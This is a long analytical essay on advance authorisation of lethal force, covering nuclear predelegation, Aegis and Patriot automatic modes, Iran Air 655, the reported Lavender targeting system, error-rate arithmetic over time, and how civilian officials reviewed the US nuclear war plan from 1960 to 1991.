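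Most of the later history is not public. Bruce Blair, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, concluded that predelegation continued at least until the late 1980s. In 1998 unnamed sources told reporters that some elements of it still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, but the White House refused to comment.

### Permission in a ship's settings

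Aegis is the system of radar, computers and missiles with which US cruisers and destroyers defend themselves and the ships around them. Crews give it permission to act through doctrine statements, which are rules of the form "if a track meets these conditions, take this action". A track is the system's running record of one object its sensors have detected. The conditions can include the object's speed, height, direction and distance, and whether it answers an electronic request to identify itself.

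Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for his book *Army of None* (2018), describes four modes of operating Aegis. In manual mode, people carry out the engagement step by step. Two intermediate modes automate more of the preparation, but a person still has to act before the ship launches a missile. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that meets the conditions unless somebody stops it. The captain decides which statements are active, and a physical key can block all firing.

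A captain in the strait might activate a statement for objects that approach from the hostile coast, fly below 30 metres and travel faster than 250 metres a second. No airliner in normal flight fits that description, but a friendly fighter flying low could. The captain would probably add a condition about identification and then have to consider what happens if the fighter's transponder fails.

The author of a doctrine statement is closer to its use than Eisenhower was to any use of his instructions. The captain who approves an automatic mode is on board when it operates, knows roughly what traffic is nearby and can switch the mode off within seconds. An author who is closer in time and place has to foresee fewer changes.

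### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot crews have a similar choice between manual and auto-fire modes. In an account published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, described it as one of the first US systems to use what is now called lethal autonomy in combat.

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, killing three aircrew, as Fox News reported. Friendly aircraft were therefore the targets in two of eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory also reported and called unacceptable. In a third incident, a Patriot battery tracked a US fighter by mistake and the pilot attacked its radar, but nobody was hurt.

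The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. FlightGlobal reported that parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so the battery was cut off from other units' information. The Army calls this operating in autonomous mode, though the newly trained crew, not the computer, launched the missile.

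Two official inquiries emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the crew had fired "in perceived self-defense in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement", according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. A British board of inquiry also accepted that the aircraft's identification had probably failed, but it gave more weight to the engagement criteria. Engineers had based Patriot's profile of an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, and the board thought it should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The crew, trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide.

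Whoever chose how broad a profile to give the computer had therefore made part of the decision long before the war. The operators fired, but the choice they faced depended on settings they had not written. Crews can follow bad criteria correctly, so Central Command's finding that the operators followed the rules is compatible with the British criticism.

The Hornet's case involved less human judgement. According to Scharre, a Patriot command post saw what looked like a ballistic missile on 2 April, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system had already been set to automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

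A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, reviewed these incidents. It concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, as SpaceNews reported from the public summary. It also blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft and the inability to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the task force called the deficiency "not exactly a surprise" and could not understand why nobody had fixed it properly.

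The same task force called Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. Both judgements can be right, because an incoming ballistic missile is easier to tell from an airliner than an anti-radiation missile is from a fighter. More involvement by operators might well have saved the Hornet. Operators already had to approve the shot at the Tornado, so more involvement would have helped there only if they had also had better information or more time.

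### When people decided: Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, and the computer held data that should have stopped him. Writers sometimes wrongly cite the case as a failure of automation.

The ship was in a gunfight with Iranian boats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the Aegis recordings, which showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one operator had associated it with a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to the area around the airport. Rogers had less than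 four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He told his superior that he intended to fire, the crew broadcast warnings, and he let the aircraft come closer than the range at which he had first planned to shoot.

Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and the unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. Once someone had called the aircraft an Iranian F-14 fighter, crew members tended to interpret what they saw to fit that label. The design also contributed, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude and he depended on others to tell him.

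Rogers also acted on advance permission, because the rules of engagement let him respond to hostile intent without waiting for an attack. The memory of the attack on the frigate USS *Stark* made restraint harder. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit it with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's automatic gun was on standby.

Whether an automatic mode would have spared Flight 655 depends on the doctrine statement the crew had written beforehand. A statement that required a descending aircraft would not have matched the airliner's recorded track. But an anxious crew might have written one covering any aircraft from Bandar Abbas that ignored warnings and came within ten miles, and Flight 655 would have met those conditions. The comparison with the Tornado does not show whether people or computers are safer in general, because people overrode good data in the Gulf and accepted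 a bad classification in Kuwait.

### Lavender and the approval of a class

Approving a class of people as targets works much like declaring a force hostile. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The inputs included contacts, membership of messaging groups and how often a person changed phones.

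At its peak, the officers said, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The number depended on the threshold score officers chose, much as the number of boats the strait drones attack depends on their recognition score. Intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. The army then gave officers general approval to use Lavender's lists, about two weeks into the war. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly confirming that the person was a man.

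The officers also said the army set in advance how many expected civilian deaths it would allow in a strike. They said the limit was 15 or 20 when the target was a junior militant, and that on several occasions the army accepted more than 100 when the target was a senior commander.

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 errors. This figure is only a rough guide, because a sample of a few hundred may not represent the whole list and the army did not attack everyone on it. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. No one could investigate that many people in that time, so almost all the judgement would have come from the score.

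The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identified militants or predicted whether a person was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently under the law and the military's own directives.

The two accounts both describe software that combines information about individuals, and in both a person approves the target. They differ on whether officers treated the software's result as one piece of evidence among several or as decisive. Logs of how long officers spent on each name and how often they rejected one could settle that question, unlike a written description of the procedure.

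Later reporting has supported parts of the story. In December 2024 *The New York Times* described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on a wide range of military targets even if each strike endangered up to 20 civilians. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after that day's Hamas attack but said it had continued to follow the law. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and its partners reported on an Israeli intelligence database of 47,653 names of people the military considered active fighters. The order is good evidence that commanders authorised a class of strikes before anyone knew the individual targets, and the database makes a list of 37,000 plausible. Neither confirms the figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent, and the public evidence for those still comes mainly from Abraham's sources.

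### How an error rate grows with time

Even a small error rate can lead to frequent mistaken attacks when a system makes many decisions. Suppose a hypothetical system in the strait sees 2,000 civilian tracks a day and wrongly classes 1 in 10,000 of them as hostile. If it fires automatically, it will attack a civilian track every five days on average.

Over 30 days the system classifies 60,000 civilian tracks. If errors are independent, the chance that it classifies them all correctly is 0.9999 to the power of 60,000, or about 0.25 per cent, so the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is 99.75 per cent. If a human operator stops nine in ten wrongful engagements, the average falls to 0.02 a day, and the chance of at least one in 30 days falls to 45 per cent.

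| Length of authorisation | Automatic fire: average wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one | With a human who stops nine in ten: average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.05 | 5% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 1 day | 0.2 | 18% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 30 days | 6 | 99.75% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 300 days | 60 | almost certain | 6 | 99.75% |

Duration matters as much as the error rate because the average number of mistakes equals tracks per day times errors per track times days. In the table, a 300-day permission with a human check that removes 90 per cent of the errors carries the same risk as a 30-day permission for automatic fire. A command that added the check and then, feeling safer, extended the permission from 30 days to 300 would not have reduced its risk.

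By the same arithmetic, a command that wanted to keep the chance of a wrongful engagement below 5 per cent could let this system fire automatically for about six hours, or for about two and a half days with the operator. To stay below 5 per cent for 30 days of automatic fire, the system would need its error rate to fall to about 1 in 1.2 million. Testers would need to examine several million civilian tracks to have much confidence in a figure that low.

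An error rate that seems negligible on a test range may be far too high in a war where many friendly aircraft are flying, as the use of Patriot in Iraq shows. The Defense Science Board's task force noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties there, with up to 60 Patriot units deployed. It estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so that even very unlikely failures could lead a battery to fire on one.

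The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. An airliner that confuses the software on Monday may fly the same route on Tuesday and confuse it again. If errors cluster like this, the chance of having none is higher than in the table, but one bad setting can cause several wrongful attacks before anyone notices. Human mistakes may cluster too. An operator who relies on the same misleading data as the computer is least likely to catch an error when the track looks hostile, so the nine-in-ten rate for catching errors could be right on average but much too high for those cases.

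A second problem with long permissions is that the facts they were based on can change, and error rates don't measure this. The wording about China in the predelegation instructions made less sense each year, even though nothing was misclassified. Little is likely to change during a six-hour permission, but the alliance that a nine-year permission was written against can end while the permission is still in force.

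### The case for advance authority

Speed is the most common argument for giving authority in advance, and for missile defence it is hard to rebut. A sea-skimming missile may come over a ship's horizon about 25 kilometres away and, at 300 metres a second, arrive in less than 90 seconds. Several may come at once. A captain who had to approve each shot could lose the ship, and the *Stark* shows that hesitation can also kill. Advance authority is easiest to defend here because the threat has a distinctive speed and height, the automatic mode can be switched on only briefly, and the target usually has nobody inside.

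The argument is weaker when the urgency comes from the attacker's own schedule. Lavender's reported targets included junior fighters whom the army mostly struck at home. Such a man does not have to be attacked within 20 seconds of appearing on a list. Israeli commanders might answer that they faced a large enemy force at the start of a war and could not investigate each member at peacetime speed. That explains why they wanted many targets quickly, but it does little to show that waiting for a better check on any one of them would have been dangerous.

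Another reason to delegate authority in advance is that communications may be lost. Without some arrangement for the President's death, a surprise attack on Washington might have prevented any response. Eisenhower's instructions covered that possibility while limiting what isolated commanders could do. The Pentagon could have reduced the need for predelegation by relying on the legal line of succession, protected command posts and better radios, but no one in 1959 could promise that these would survive a nuclear attack.

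A commander who loses contact with headquarters also loses access to what headquarters knows, a drawback that supporters of this argument tend to underrate. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to act alone partly because its communications equipment had not arrived, and for the same reason it could not ask other units what they saw. In the strait, jamming might lead a commander to switch the drones to automatic fire when nobody could tell him that a convoy of merchant ships had changed course. It would therefore be sensible to make the authority to fire narrower than the ordinary rules when communications are lost, perhaps allowing fire only at missiles and at boats that have already fired. The 1964 instructions, under which commanders could not spare China, were broader than the ordinary rules.

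Advance authority also gives lawyers and officials time to think. Eisenhower could spend two years removing loose phrases from a document that a frightened general might otherwise have had to improvise. Before a ship sails, engineers can test a doctrine statement against recorded traffic, and a lawyer can ask which civilian aircraft would meet the statement's conditions. This is an advantage over a decision like Rogers's, which he made in minutes during a gunfight.

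Time to think helps only if people can foresee which details matter and use the time to examine them. Officials had years to decide how broadly Patriot should define an anti-radiation missile, yet the British board still found the definition too wide. Some legal judgements are also hard to make in advance. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. A general limit of 20 civilians cannot replace that comparison, because 20 deaths may be excessive for one target and lawful for another. Such a limit is useful for referring strikes above it to a more senior officer, but it becomes dangerous when officers treat every strike below it as already approved.

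The arguments therefore support brief, narrow permissions against easily recognised targets, and they weaken as the target category becomes vaguer or the period longer. An expiry date helps because somebody has to renew the permission, though a busy officer may do so without thinking. The six-hour limit on the strait drones would do more good if the officer extending it first had to review what the system had nearly attacked in the previous six hours, including the tracks an operator had stopped it from attacking.

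## How the US nuclear war plan withstood civilian review, 1960 to 1991

In December 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's last defence secretary, approved SIOP-62, the first Single Integrated Operational Plan. Over the next three decades, presidents, defence secretaries, scientists and admirals complained that the plan would use too many weapons and kill too many people. Planners revised it almost every year and gave the President more ways to limit an attack, but the planned attacks stayed huge until a group of Pentagon civilians obtained deep cuts around 1989 to 1991.

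No version of the SIOP is public, so historians work from memoranda, cables and partly censored official histories. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr 2004) includes many of these for the first plan. If US leaders had struck first, on warning of an imminent Soviet attack, the full force would have carried 3,240 weapons to 1,060 aim points in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who read Navy files on the plan before the Navy closed them again, put the expected dead at 285 million. The plan had 16 options, according to *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007), but they depended on how much time the forces had to launch, and none offered a President a different kind of war.

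### Who could read the plan

The planners created a special security category for the plan, Extremely Sensitive Information, on top of the usual clearances. In 2004 Burr thought it possible that no civilian official had ever seen the plan itself, although the review of the late 1980s makes that doubtful. Reading it would not have helped most officials much, because it seems to have consisted largely of strike timing sheets, which set out when each bomber and missile had to reach its target so that the weapons did not destroy one another. Even an official with every clearance would have needed a planner to explain why four weapons were assigned to one town.

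Civilian officials also had difficulty seeing the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan, the document one step above the SIOP, in which the Joint Chiefs assigned wartime missions to each command. Ellsberg, who also worked on war plans at the Pentagon, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* that the Chiefs concealed this plan from civilian officials, and that officers kept even its name out of papers they sent to the defence secretary's office. Ellsberg became a fierce critic of the plans, but the National Security Archive refers readers to his account of the capabilities plan's secrecy in the 1960s. The edition for 1965 set the objective of defeating "the Soviet Bloc alone or in combination with the Asian communist Bloc". The decision whether to fight China as well as the Soviet Union belongs to the President, and officials who could not read the plan could not check how the Chiefs had expressed it.

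The staff who wrote the SIOP worked at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command in Omaha, Nebraska, some 1,600 kilometres from Washington. They were there because of a bargain between the armed services. The Air Force wanted to command the Navy's new missile submarines, and the Navy refused. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls proposing that the Air Force drop that demand and settle for a single plan, which a joint staff would write alongside Strategic Air Command. The Air Force also argued that only Omaha had the computers for the job, which seems to have persuaded Gates. In October 1960, after Eisenhower had approved the arrangement, a Navy inquiry found that Strategic Air Command used computers for less than 5 per cent of its targeting work.

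Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, had told Eisenhower that the Joint Chiefs would find it very difficult to review target lists that another body had drawn up. General Thomas Power ran both Strategic Air Command and the new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, and his own officers filled most of the staff's posts. So the people who flew most of the weapons also chose the targets, worked out how many weapons each needed and briefed anyone who came to check. The Joint Chiefs kept a liaison group in Omaha and set up a working group to analyse the plan. But Gates, the Chiefs and the senior commanders had only a couple of weeks, in late November and early December 1960, to review the finished plan.

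In 1970 Strategic Air Command could still limit what civilian officials learned about the plan by controlling the briefings. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, flew to Omaha that March to learn about the plan. The head of Strategic Air Command reported to Washington that the briefings had gone well and that his staff had "deliberately not gone into" certain aspects of it, according to *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005). Kissinger could not have asked about these omissions without knowing of them. Outside the executive branch there was almost no scrutiny, since Congress had little access and the earliest press reference to the SIOP that Burr knows of dates from December 1973.

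### How guidance became a number of weapons

Presidents set aims, and planners had to turn them into choices of targets and weapons. In February 1960 Eisenhower accepted a study which concluded that the United States could "prevail" in a nuclear war only by attacking a mix of military, government and urban-industrial targets. The Joint Chiefs then wrote a targeting policy with damage criteria. The released text is heavily censored, but Burr thinks the policy probably required a 90 per cent probability of achieving each of three levels of damage: severe damage to nuclear forces, moderate damage to control centres, and the destruction of half the industrial floor space in the cities attacked.

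A damage criterion largely determines the size of the force. Suppose one weapon has a probability *p* of destroying a target, allowing for the chance that it fails to launch, is shot down or misses. If the weapons succeed or fail independently, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if three weapons in four arrive and four in five of those destroy the target, *p* is 0.6. One weapon then gives a 60 per cent chance of destroying the target, two give 84 per cent, three give 93.6 per cent and four give 97.4 per cent. Raising the criterion from 80 to 95 per cent therefore doubles the number of weapons needed for each target, from two to four.

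| Required probability of destruction | Weapons per target if each succeeds 40% of the time | If each succeeds 60% of the time | If each succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 95% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose there are 1,000 targets and each weapon has a 60 per cent chance of destroying its target. Raising the required chance of destroying each target from 80 to 95 per cent increases the number of weapons needed from 2,000 to 4,000. The extra 2,000 weapons would destroy about 134 more targets on average, because the first two weapons aimed at each target would already have destroyed most of the targets.

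Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, told Robert McNamara in February 1961 that cutting the criterion from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the force, and raising it to 99 per cent would double it. This follows from the formula for the number of weapons, log(1 − *C*) divided by log(1 − *p*), where *C* is the criterion and *p* is the success rate. The logarithm of 0.01 is exactly twice that of 0.1, and the logarithm of 0.3 is about half of it. The ratios are the same whatever the success rate, apart from rounding to whole weapons. A President who approved the aim of prevailing had not chosen between 70 and 99 per cent, although the higher figure requires almost four times as many weapons.

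Most of the planners' other assumptions also increased the number of weapons. They counted only blast damage and ignored fire, which would have destroyed much of any city they hit. If fire raised a weapon's chance of destroying a target from 60 to 80 per cent, meeting a 95 per cent criterion would take two weapons instead of four. They also assumed that a weapon that missed its aim point did no damage, though Burke pointed out that misses would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". The Chiefs had asked for at least a 75 per cent assurance that the weapons would arrive, and Burr reports that the Omaha staff planned for an average of 85 per cent. When McNamara asked how many weapons the planners would assign to a target like Hiroshima or Nagasaki under these criteria, he was told three of 80 kilotons each, compared with the one 22-kiloton bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945.

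### The first objections, 1960 and 1961

Eisenhower had worried about excessive destruction since 1958, when he saw a study that assumed a weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He wanted planners to find the targets whose loss would paralyse the country, rather than aim for what he called "100 per cent pulverization". In November 1960, before Gates and the Chiefs had approved SIOP-62, he sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha with two assistants. Power cooperated only because the President had signed a letter giving Kistiakowsky roughly the authority of a defence secretary.

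Kistiakowsky received briefings and examined how the staff built the plan. He doubted the damage criteria and the decision to count only blast damage. The staff used the same target list for striking first and for retaliating, so after a Soviet attack five weapons might fall on a base whose bombers had already left. He also thought the forces on alert would do so much damage in a first strike that the follow-on forces might be unnecessary. Despite his good access and sound criticisms, he called the plan the best that could be expected in the circumstances and advised Eisenhower to put it into effect.

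The report alarmed Eisenhower, who had about two months left in office and told his naval aide that the plan frightened the devil out of him. Gates passed the report to the Joint Chiefs on 20 January 1961, the day he left the Pentagon. In March the head of the Air Force replied with a complaint about a statistical comparison in an appendix and avoided the main criticisms. The Joint Staff, the officers who work for the Chiefs, recommended waiting for comments from the planning staff in Omaha, whose work was under review. The Omaha staff finished its comments, the most detailed response to the report, in June. By then the decision that the review was meant to inform had been made, and SIOP-62 had been in force since 1 April.

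Several senior officers who understood weapons as well as Power did made similar criticisms. Army leaders objected to the fallout from bombs that exploded at ground level and called the attacks on cities indiscriminate. Felt, the Pacific commander, warned that fallout made American weapons "a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy". General George Decker, the head of the Army, thought the planners had assigned every available weapon to the enemy, when they should have started from an objective and worked out what it required. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked whether the plan could spare China if it was not fighting in the war. According to Kaplan, Power answered that this "would really screw up the plan".

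None of these objections changed SIOP-62. Burke concluded that critics could not stop it and should treat it as a good first effort, then press for revisions. The Chiefs, including the critics, found it satisfactory. The Army and Navy had a stake in objecting, since they were competing with the Air Force for money, and Burke accused Air Force leaders of using Communist methods to win power in the Pentagon. But Shoup's service had the least at stake in nuclear weapons, and any President might have asked his question about China. These critics had seen the plan's contents and could follow the calculations, so ignorance alone cannot explain how it survived.

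### McNamara's options and the review of 1964

McNamara visited Omaha two weeks after he took office. The Navy's senior representative there thought that his questions about probabilities were penetrating but that his knowledge of weapons effects was weak. McNamara disliked the damage criteria, and he worried that assigning four weapons to a target to ensure that one arrived would cause "fantastic" fallout if several arrived. But he mainly asked for a choice of attacks, so that a President could strike Soviet forces while sparing cities, and hold weapons in reserve as a threat.

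The next version, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962 and provided five options, two for striking first on warning of an attack and three for retaliating. Each combined strikes on nuclear forces, other military forces and cities in a different way. A President could also withhold attacks on particular countries, so Shoup and the others had some effect. The planners counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action, but one insider later described the result as "five choices for massive retaliation". The guidance still required a 90 per cent expectancy of severe damage to nuclear sites, and significant damage to 70 per cent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. According to Burr, the plan assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

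McNamara had known since his first visit that a lower criterion would cut the force, but he seems to have been selective about which disputes with the military he pursued. In an interview for NPR's *'The Bomb' Presents A 'Secret History' Of Nuclear War Planning In America*, Kaplan described an argument over how many intercontinental missiles to build. Satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had four, and Bundy, the national security adviser, wanted to halve McNamara's programme of 1,200. McNamara replied that the Chiefs had wanted 2,000 and that he could not go lower without provoking a rebellion among the military. Years later, he told a biographer that he and the President knew roughly how to cut back a strike in an emergency, but conceded that he had never modified the plan to include realistic alternatives. White House staff had sketched one during the Berlin crisis of 1961,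 when Carl Kaysen studied a much smaller first strike. But improvising during a nuclear crisis would have meant abandoning the timing sheets on which the whole attack depended.

In June 1964 General Maxwell Taylor, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, circulated a review of the guidance behind the plan. The Joint Staff had written the review, so access was not a problem, but there was no outsider to ask awkward questions. The review goes through the elements of the existing guidance in their original order and answers Taylor's questions under each. A review organised this way can improve the wording of each element, but it gives nobody much reason to ask whether the elements belong together.

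The Joint Staff reaffirmed all five options. It described the 90 per cent criterion as "highly desirable and probably attainable with the available forces". The guidance set 95 per cent for the highest-priority nuclear targets. The Joint Staff acknowledged that meeting such figures might not be an efficient use of weapons, and recommended more specific instructions. It judged the criterion against the available forces, but the criterion was supposed to determine how many forces the country needed. If planners set it according to what the existing force could achieve, it will rise when the force grows and then be used to justify the larger force.

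The same review shows most clearly how planners turned a political phrase into numbers. The largest retaliatory option aimed partly to destroy the Soviet Union and China as "viable" societies. For the Soviet Union, the Joint Staff thought that destroying 70 per cent of industrial floor space would be enough. China was harder because 84 per cent of its people lived in the countryside. Killing 30 per cent of the population, or 212 million people, would have required what the Joint Staff called an "exorbitant weight of effort". The existing guidance called for destroying 50 Chinese cities and 70 per cent of industrial floor space. The Joint Staff proposed destroying 30 cities and 50 per cent of floor space and killing 30 per cent of the urban population, and concluded that China would still no longer be a viable nation. Both sets of figures satisfied the aim, so approving it would have given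 a civilian no influence over which set the planners used.

Taylor thought the order of target priorities needed to be re-examined. The major recommendations should have gone to McNamara, but the National Security Archive has found no record of what he did with them.

### Nixon, Kissinger and the guidance of 1974

Nixon received his first SIOP briefing a week after his inauguration in January 1969. He and Kissinger found the options too destructive to be credible as threats in a crisis over Europe or the Middle East. Kissinger asked for smaller attacks, but the Joint Chiefs reported that the plan was fine as it stood and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the covering memorandum from Melvin Laird, the defence secretary.

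Judging by figures in Burr, the five options by 1971 differed less than they appeared to on paper. The largest used about 4,200 weapons against 6,500 installations, many of them close together. The smallest, for striking nuclear forces alone or for retaliating against military targets, used about 3,200, so a President who chose it would still have launched about three-quarters as many weapons.

In 1972 Laird asked John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, to lead a panel to assess whether the plans were flexible enough for a crisis. The panel proposed keeping the existing options as major attacks and adding selective and limited ones. One of Kissinger's staff saw a chance to settle an issue that had "for too long" been "out of the President's control". Nixon signed a directive in January 1974, and that April James Schlesinger, by then defence secretary, issued new guidance for planning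 the use of nuclear weapons. The guidance took effect in the plan of early 1976, seven years after Nixon's first briefing.

The 1974 guidance asked for the right kind of change, but it was detailed about large attacks and vague about limited ones. The criterion for some targets could still be 90 per cent or more, and planners still ignored fire damage. They had to decide for themselves what "limited" meant. The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The Bomb’ offers a chilling reminder of the dangerous futility* relates, from Kaplan's book *The Bomb* (2020), that Kissinger reportedly screamed "Are you out of your minds?" when the Joint Chiefs showed him a limited option for answering a Soviet invasion of Iran with 200 nuclear weapons.

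### What the planners said in reply

The planners had reasons for secrecy. An enemy who learned the timing of the strikes, or which countries a President might spare, could move forces out of danger or attack the bombers on their way. Leaks were a real possibility, and by 1973 White House officials feared that Ellsberg, who had already given the press a secret history of the Vietnam War, had also revealed nuclear targeting secrets. These risks were a good reason not to publish the plan, but a much weaker reason to withhold parts of it from Kissinger, who advised the one person who could order the attack. The officers in Omaha could instead have shown everything to a few cleared civilians.

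Deterrence was their main argument for high damage criteria. General Nathan Twining, who was Chairman of the Joint Chiefs when work on a single plan began, wrote in 1959 that prevailing was so important that "any error in judgment should be on the safe side". Civilian planners at the State Department raised a similar concern in 1973, when they warned Kissinger that limited options might weaken deterrence and make officials too confident that they could control a nuclear war. But Soviet leaders could not see the damage criteria, so the difference between 90 and 95 per cent could influence them only through the size of the American arsenal. They had reason to interpret a large force aimed at their missile and bomber bases as preparation for a first strike, and former Soviet generals later told interviewers that they had consistently feared such a strike.

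The planners were often right on technical matters. Early strikes were meant to destroy air defences and open corridors for later bombers, so a President who spared one country might expose crews flying over the next. The planning staff argued that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". They also doubted that limited nuclear war was possible, because the Soviets might not recognise an attack as limited, and communications might fail, leaving commanders to improvise under their predelegated authority. A Pentagon study for Nixon's staff supported their doubts about limited war, finding that US command centres could carry out a prepared attack but could not reliably direct a limited war.

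These doubts about control are sensible, but they do not affect how many weapons a target needs. Someone who believes that every nuclear war will be total can still ask why a fourth weapon is aimed at a factory that the first three will almost certainly have destroyed. The planners' expertise hindered review of these calculations, because outsiders who lacked it tended to argue about strategy instead.

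Missile accuracy can help test whether those calculations were entrenched. Planners assigned several weapons to a target partly because each was unreliable or inaccurate. Half the warheads from the first Minuteman missile would have landed within 1.1 nautical miles of the aim point. For its successor, which entered service in late 1965, the distance was about 0.3 nautical miles. Other things being equal, better accuracy raises the success rate, and the formula then gives fewer weapons per target. Planners could have used some of that gain to reduce the force. *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that the number of targets had fallen only twice in the previous 45 years, and that weapons added through technical advances quickly received new targets. Some of the growth was reasonable, since the Soviet Union had built many more missiles and put them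 in hardened silos. But if improved weapons never reduce the requirement, that is a strong sign that the planning system is entrenched.

Strategic Air Command had a financial reason to keep the plan as it was. Drawing on Kaplan's book, The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* describes how the command used the number of targets to justify its weapons, while also finding targets for the weapons it already had. In the 1980s its commander, General Jack Chain, told a Senate committee, "I need 10,000 weapons because I have 10,000 targets." Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff in the early 1960s, said in retirement that overkill had built up the command's prestige and created the need for more forces and a larger budget. He was a Navy officer and unsympathetic to the Air Force's claims, but he had watched the planners at work for two years.

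### The review led by Franklin Miller

Franklin Miller, a Pentagon civil servant, was directly in charge of nuclear deterrence and targeting policy from 1985 to 2001, according to All Things Nuclear's *The Honorable Frank Miller*. He began by noticing that he could not find the limited options that defence secretaries had requested since the 1960s in the briefings Strategic Air Command gave him. Anyone with his clearances could have noticed this. He and a small staff then examined which weapons the planners had assigned to which targets.

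Kaplan told NPR some of what they found. The plan assigned 17 weapons to an Arctic bomber base that was usable for only a few months of the year, and 69 to a single missile-defence site near Moscow. If planners needed 69 weapons for a 90 per cent chance of destroying that site, each weapon would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of success. They may have assumed that the site would shoot down nearly every weapon. Kaplan says US officials learned after the Cold War that it could not have shot down any.

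The number of weapons assigned within 50 miles of Moscow had reached 689, partly because the work was divided among planners who did not know what the others were doing. The Strategy Bridge gives the example of a factory, the defence ministry and a railway yard, close enough together for one weapon to destroy all three, but each assigned to a different planner. If each weapon has a 60 per cent chance of success and the plan requires a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target, three separate targets need twelve weapons, while one shared aim point needs four. If all twelve were aimed where any of them could destroy all three targets, the chance that a given target survived would be less than 1 in 50,000. In 1960 the planning staff had avoided this duplication by grouping neighbouring installations into "target islands" with a common aim point. By the 1980s the rules on who could see which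 part of the plan apparently kept even the planners from noticing it.

Miller's staff kept the existing policy on what kinds of target to attack and examined how many weapons each target needed. The United States then had about 12,000 strategic nuclear weapons, and by Kaplan's account the review reduced the requirement to 5,888. The removal of targets in Eastern Europe and other changes at the end of the Cold War lowered it to about 3,000. If these figures are right, roughly two-thirds of the total reduction came from correcting the calculations.

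The review and the collapse of Soviet power overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. By April 1991 planners had already deleted the East European targets, and General Lee Butler, who had replaced Chain at Strategic Air Command, was describing further cuts for the next plan. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the Defense Department had reduced the number of nuclear targets by more than a third since 1989. Planners who would once have resisted every cut were losing their main enemy and expected arms treaties.

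Sources also disagree about who deserves the credit. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times reported that military leaders, not civilians, had asked for the latest review, and that the Joint Chiefs had endorsed it before sending it to Dick Cheney, the defence secretary. Kaplan mainly credits Miller. Butler had reason to present the cuts as the military's own, and a reviewer for the Arms Control Association notes that Kaplan's sympathies clearly lie with the civilians. The accounts may describe different stages of the same work, with civilians exposing the duplication and a new commander adopting the result. Kaplan's account is more specific about what was found in the plan, so it is probably the better guide to how the change began.

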